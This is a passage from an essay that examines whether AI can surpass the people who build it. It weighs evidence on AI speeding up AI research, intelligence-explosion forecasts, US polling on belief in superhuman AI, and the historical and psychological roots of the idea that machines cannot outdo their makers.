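Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to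 measure.

The bottlenecks Thorstad describes also limit how much partial automation can do. If AI did a quarter of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go only about 1.33 times as fast. For the gains to keep growing, AI would have to take over or speed up much of the rest.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

A lot of research takes judgement, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this judgement separately from programming. They gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing the best training data for a small language model. The models could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a coding agent ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent, with at least two experts on each problem.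 Models and experts each had up to 40 hours on a single powerful chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

Models' efficiency on this test doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. But the researchers found no acceleration in the quality of the final results from the same runs, with scores doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. As with chess ratings, how fast progress appears to be depends heavily on the measure.

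Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by how original their ideas were. None contained an important component that wasn't already in the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the result doesn't clearly support Lovelace's view.

The test leaves out some of the hardest parts of research. The models did not have to choose which problems were worth solving, and they could quickly check how well they were doing. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems this could be due to chance.

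### Why this does not settle *r*

This evidence shows that AI is speeding up AI research, so the first turn of Good's loop has begun, with people still involved. It does not show whether the loop will keep accelerating. Estimating *r* would require measuring the pace of progress at several levels of machine intelligence while holding people, chips and money constant, whereas METR compared only two periods. A doubled pace would fit the start of an explosion, but it could equally be a one-off gain from the first really good coding agents, after which progress continues steadily at the new speed.

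The best attempt so far to work out whether the loop can sustain itself is an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which Jaffe and Sherburn describe. In the model, each extra point on a general index of AI ability must increase research effort by about 17% for AI to keep speeding up algorithmic progress on its own. From the gains companies had reported, Cunningham and colleagues estimated an increase of only about 9%.

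Their estimate left out AI's growing skill at choosing experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added it, progress became self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues considered plausible, if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, progress became self-sustaining only for the more optimistic values, and only if experiments took up no more than about 30% of the budget. The result therefore depends on assumptions about a fully automated laboratory, which nobody has yet run.

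### How soon?

Forecasts differ for much the same reason. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a forecasting model by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. With Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, the model gave a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. The faster improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn measured moved the median to late 2028. It also raised, from 51% to 88%, the chance that better research judgement alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that skills they did not test improve just as fast.

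The researcher Ege Erdil argued for a much longer wait in a 2025 essay, "The case for multi-decade AI timelines". Erdil doubted that automating AI research would set off an explosion by itself, partly because research also needs computing power for experiments. The essay predates METR's assessment and TasteVal, but neither removes that need.

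## Why does the intuition persist in public debate?

Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about when machines will surpass people, while those who hold the intuition think they never will. Polls suggest that few people are sure of this, though many hold weaker versions of it.

### How many people hold it

The polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults around the start of April how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people". It had asked 1,132 adults the same question a year earlier (YouGov, 2025).

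| Answer | March 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It already is | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 22% | 24% |
| Not very likely | 15% | 13% |
| Not likely at all | 9% | 14% |
| Not sure | 17% | 19% |

The 14% who answered "not likely at all" in 2026 come closest to holding the strong form of the intuition. Some may have had other reasons for their answer, such as expecting governments to stop the research. So probably no more than about one American in seven is confident that a machine could never be more intelligent than people.

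This group grew over a year even though AI improved quickly, and the share who thought superhuman AI was likely or already here fell from 60% to 54%. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so part of the change may be chance. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) warns that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, which makes it hard to tell a lasting trend from a temporary change.

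A different wording makes the intuition look far more popular. When Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults in October, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". 64% also thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can, which it could do without surpassing people. But 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people could not control it, which is hard to reconcile with the first prediction. Since 61% and 63% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have thought both likely.

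All five predictions won a majority, including the destruction of humanity, at 53%. The published answers include no "not sure" option. Many people probably have no settled view and agree with any plausible statement a pollster offers.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) may instead overstate how many people expect superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Of those surveyed, 67% expected developers to build superhuman AI and 23% expected something to prevent it. But respondents had just read that companies intended to build it, and that many researchers thought it could follow soon after AI reached the level of human experts.

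Doubts about AI's originality are more common than the strong form of the intuition. In April 2026, 28% told YouGov that they did not trust AI at all to create original ideas, twice the share who ruled out superhuman intelligence. Trust isn't quite the same as ability, since some people may think AI steals its ideas. In a July YouGov poll of 1,110 adults about ability, reported in *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 44% thought AI was better than people at questions that need factual knowledge and 18% thought it was worse. For questions that need creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% worse.

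People also expect surprisingly little progress. In the April poll, respondents compared AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, now and in ten years. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better and 28% thought it would be in ten years. For creating software, the figures were 34% and 37%. The share who chose AI rose by no more than nine points for any kind of work. Many of those who expect AI to become more intelligent than people "eventually" must either have a distant date in mind or not connect intelligence with being good at a job.

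People still state the intuition plainly. Commenting on the October 2025 poll in Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, the technology columnist Jerry Hildenbrand wrote that machinery is not intelligent and that "the only thinking and learning being done is by the folks programming it". But he added that he would have answered mostly as the majority did, because he thought people could use AI to ruin themselves. His position is consistent, since a machine doesn't have to be intelligent to do enormous harm.

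### Big effects and big causes

One explanation for the intuition is that people generally expect causes to match their effects. LeBoeuf and Norton (2012), in *Consequence-Cause Matching*, found that people tend to infer bigger causes for events with bigger consequences. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory Preferences for Complexity Matching*, found a similar preference for complex explanations of complex events. Someone who thinks about machines in this way will infer brilliant programmers from a computer's brilliant achievement, as Paley inferred God from living things.

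This would explain why the intuition is older than computers and why people who have never read Descartes share it. The habit is also sensible most of the time, because better watches usually come from better watchmakers. But neither pair of researchers asked about makers and their machines. To test this directly, researchers could describe the same machine to every participant, vary only how impressive its results were, and ask how intelligent its designers must have been.

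A second psychological explanation is that people like to think of themselves as special. The July poll fits poorly with the simplest version of this idea. YouGov asked respondents to compare AI's thinking with their own and with that of 13 public figures. More respondents rated themselves below AI than above it, and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only public figure for whom the reverse was true.

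People seem more protective of particular abilities. In April, 10% thought AI was better than professionals at making complex ethical decisions, while 58% thought it was worse. *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. If that is typical, news of a machine's success won't do much to weaken people's belief that they are special, because they can base that belief on something machines still can't do.

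### When a machine passes the test

Standards for machines can move in the same way. In 2024, only six in ten Americans counted chatbots, virtual assistants and talking humanoid robots as examples of AI, according to *How Americans View AI Tools* (Gustafson, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024). The paper suggests a "moving goalpost effect", in which people think of AI as whatever they don't have yet. But some respondents may just not have known how these products work.

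In *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for Fortune magazine, Burck (1964) quoted a thought experiment by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. They imagined a very large program, written by many people over a long period, that could take in a rich environment and change itself in response to experience. They thought it might eventually surprise people in the way a creative work does, and people would then have to call it creative or change their definition of creativity. Burck replied that people might well change the definition, since critics felt that Newell and Simon had left out human motives and emotions.

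Changing a standard can be reasonable. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could do nothing else of interest. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned that a program can play it well without being generally intelligent.

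Dropping a test only because a machine has passed it, and refusing to name another in advance, is more suspicious. Simon named his tests in 1957, when he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover an important mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value. He was far too optimistic, since chess alone took forty years. But a sceptic who had accepted the theorem as a fair test in 1957 would have had to concede by 2026.

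### A sentence with two meanings

People can also defend the intuition by changing what it means. "Nothing comes out of a computer that people did not put in" is true if it means that everything a computer does results from its hardware, program and data, but false if it means that a person must have had every skill or made every discovery first.

Someone who hears about the proof can fall back on the true meaning and point out that people built the chips and wrote the mathematics Claude learned from. No machine could be a counterexample to that. Later the same person may use the false meaning to conclude that machines will never outthink us. The switch is easy to miss, even for the person making it, because the words stay the same.

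The sentence is true of people in the same sense that it is true of machines. Burck reported Newell and Simon's argument that genes program a person at birth, and that the person's talents then depend on how they absorb and use their experiences. Nobody concludes from this that people can't exceed their parents or teachers.

The two meanings were once much closer. Burck wrote that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". He thought that making one write like Shakespeare would require someone to work out exactly what makes Shakespeare so good, then turn the answer into extremely detailed rules. The program would probably be several times as long as Shakespeare's works, and writing it might take more talent than Shakespeare had.

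That was a fair account of most programming in 1964, so the sentence sounded obvious. People still repeat it, although a language model learns from the plays themselves.

### Reassuring the customers

Computer makers had a commercial reason to repeat the idea that machines cannot exceed their creators, since managers might hesitate to buy a machine that could outthink them. Histories of AI, such as Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think*, describe how talk of thinking machines worried IBM's customers, and how the company answered that computers do only what people tell them to.

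Burck's article is an example of such reassurance. He opens with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction magazines, then considers the fear that computers will leave most people in a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role". One of the main people he cites against this fear is Arthur Samuel, who was by then a consultant to IBM's director of research and was consistently beaten by his own checkers program.

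Samuel told Fortune that the program won only through its memory, accuracy and speed. He thought teaching a machine to be intelligent seemed to take "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding," than the machine itself would have. He expected machines to program other machines one day, and even to design more powerful ones. But he thought people would have to show them how, so man, as "the great originator", would stay on top.

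This is the intuition restated as a point about engineering, and Samuel's own program already counted against it.

Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. He guessed that the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. But he gave the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which brings the total to about $10 billion, one hundred-millionth of his estimate. The mistaken estimate was very comforting, though neither figure is much evidence of how hard it is to build a mind.

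One article can't show how much this kind of reassurance affected the public, and Samuel seems to have been sincere, since he had argued much the same against Wiener in a scientific journal. People also had a better reason to doubt the enthusiasts, because their forecasts kept failing. In 1964 Simon still stood by his ten-year predictions, with three years to go. Anyone who bet against him on chess would have won easily and had good reason to be wary of his next forecast. After a few decades of failed forecasts, people would naturally go from thinking "they are always wrong about when" to thinking "it can't happen".

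### Minds that are not machines

Some people doubt that machines can surpass us because they think machines can't have minds. The Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova* (2025) sets out a Catholic version of this view. It accepts that AI can rival or surpass people in how quickly and skillfully it produces things such as text and images. But it regards intelligence as belonging to the whole person, who has a body, relationships, moral responsibility and a desire for truth and for God. It therefore calls AI a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

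On its own terms, the Vatican's position is hardly a forecast of what machines will be able to do. A machine could beat the best scientists at every problem and still lack what the Vatican means by intelligence. A Catholic who accepts the Vatican's note could consistently expect machines to outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and might then think it even more important to remember what the machines lack.

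Writers connected with the Discovery Institute, an American organisation known for promoting intelligent design, make stronger claims about what machines can do. *Machines cannot take over*, published on the institute's website Mind Matters, collects several of their arguments, none of which appeals to God. The engineer Robert Marks, who worked with Dembski on the search theorems, argues that a bigger computer can still only calculate, just as a bigger truck can still only haul things. He points out that the simple machine Turing described in the 1930s could in principle do anything today's fastest computers do.

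Marks is right about Turing's machine, but his comparison doesn't show that machines must fall short of people unless thinking involves something other than calculating, which is disputed. The phrase "in principle" also leaves out how long a machine takes. To rival a mathematician, it would have to find proofs in a reasonable time, such as a day rather than a billion years.

Eric Holloway argues that people do more than calculate. Someone can understand a sign they have never seen by guessing what another person is trying to tell them. Holloway thinks this creates mutual information between the two minds, and he cites a theorem that no mixture of chance and fixed rules can increase it. But a person who guesses correctly can draw on years of experience with signs and other people. Language models also interpret sentences they have never seen, by drawing on the text they learned from. The example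 therefore doesn't show that people can do something no machine could.

The same article cites Chollet for the view that an intelligence cannot design one greater than itself, but leaves out his qualification that civilisation might do so. The omission turns his claim about how research works into the old rule that a maker must be greater than what it makes.

Someone who believes that minds are not mechanisms has little reason to change their view when a machine proves a theorem, because they can class the proof as calculation. Their view of minds is respectable, but it doesn't imply any limit on what machines can achieve. Many people seem to treat what minds are and what machines can achieve as separate subjects. In the April 2026 YouGov poll, 54% thought AI was or probably would be more intelligent than people, but only 40% thought some AI systems were conscious or probably would be.

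### "Science fiction" as a dismissal

Critics can also dismiss a forecast by comparing it to fantasy. Winikoff (2017), a professor of information science in New Zealand, called superintelligence "completely speculative" and wrote that people could just as well worry about cats developing telepathy and taking over the world. He contrasted it with risks such as asteroid strikes, which are known to be possible because they have happened. But by that standard, nobody in 1940 should have worried about nuclear weapons, because none had been built yet.

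Winikoff also made better arguments. He noted that human-level intelligence is known to be possible, whereas nobody knows whether intelligence has an upper limit. Skydivers don't accelerate for ever, because air resistance limits them to a terminal velocity. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence can grow without limit, but the limit could be far above human level, just as a skydiver's terminal velocity of around 200 kilometres an hour is several times faster than anyone can run.

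Calling a forecast "science fiction" works the same way as the telepathic cats example, but in fewer words. It associates the forecast with films that everyone knows are invented, so the speaker doesn't have to say which step in the argument is wrong. But a forecast isn't less likely to come true because it appeared in a novel first.

By 2026 journalists were using the phrase to describe how much opinion had changed. The Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) called the risk of AI escaping human control "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. In the poll it reported, about eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned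 about a threat to human survival, though people worried much more about others using AI to do harm. Neither poll shows how many people expect machines to surpass humans, because people can want to control a machine without believing it is intelligent.

Labels may not change many minds. Calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made almost no difference to people's opinions of them, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for language that makes AI sound human. In the study, Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, including whether AI would match human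 doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years.

Among the 815 people in the final sample, the wording had little or no effect on answers, but the views of the 97 who instead read articles warning of catastrophe changed substantially. Hou and colleagues caution that human-like language might still matter over years of exposure. They did not test the phrase "science fiction", but their results suggest that, at least in the short run, the content of what people read affects their views more than the vocabulary does.

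### People who changed their minds

People who know more about AI are more likely to expect it to surpass us. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do. Among high scorers, 77% expected developers to build superhuman AI, compared with 54% of low scorers. Of the people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, only 59% expected it. YouGov likewise found that people who use AI a lot are more likely to rate it above humans. Experience may be changing their minds, or people who already think highly of AI may use it more and read more about it.

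Hofstadter, one of the clearest individual cases, spent decades arguing that computers were very far from human thought. The unexpected speed of recent progress changed his mind. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said he now expected machines to eclipse people before long, and that watching some of his deepest beliefs collapse had been traumatic.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a smaller change of mind, about timing, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026). He had not claimed that machines could never surpass people, but earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

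Both men responded to what machines had done, and neither needed a new argument about creators and their creations. But results persuade only people who are willing to accept them as evidence. Samuel repeatedly lost to his own program, yet he attributed the losses to its memory and speed and still believed that people would remain superior to machines.
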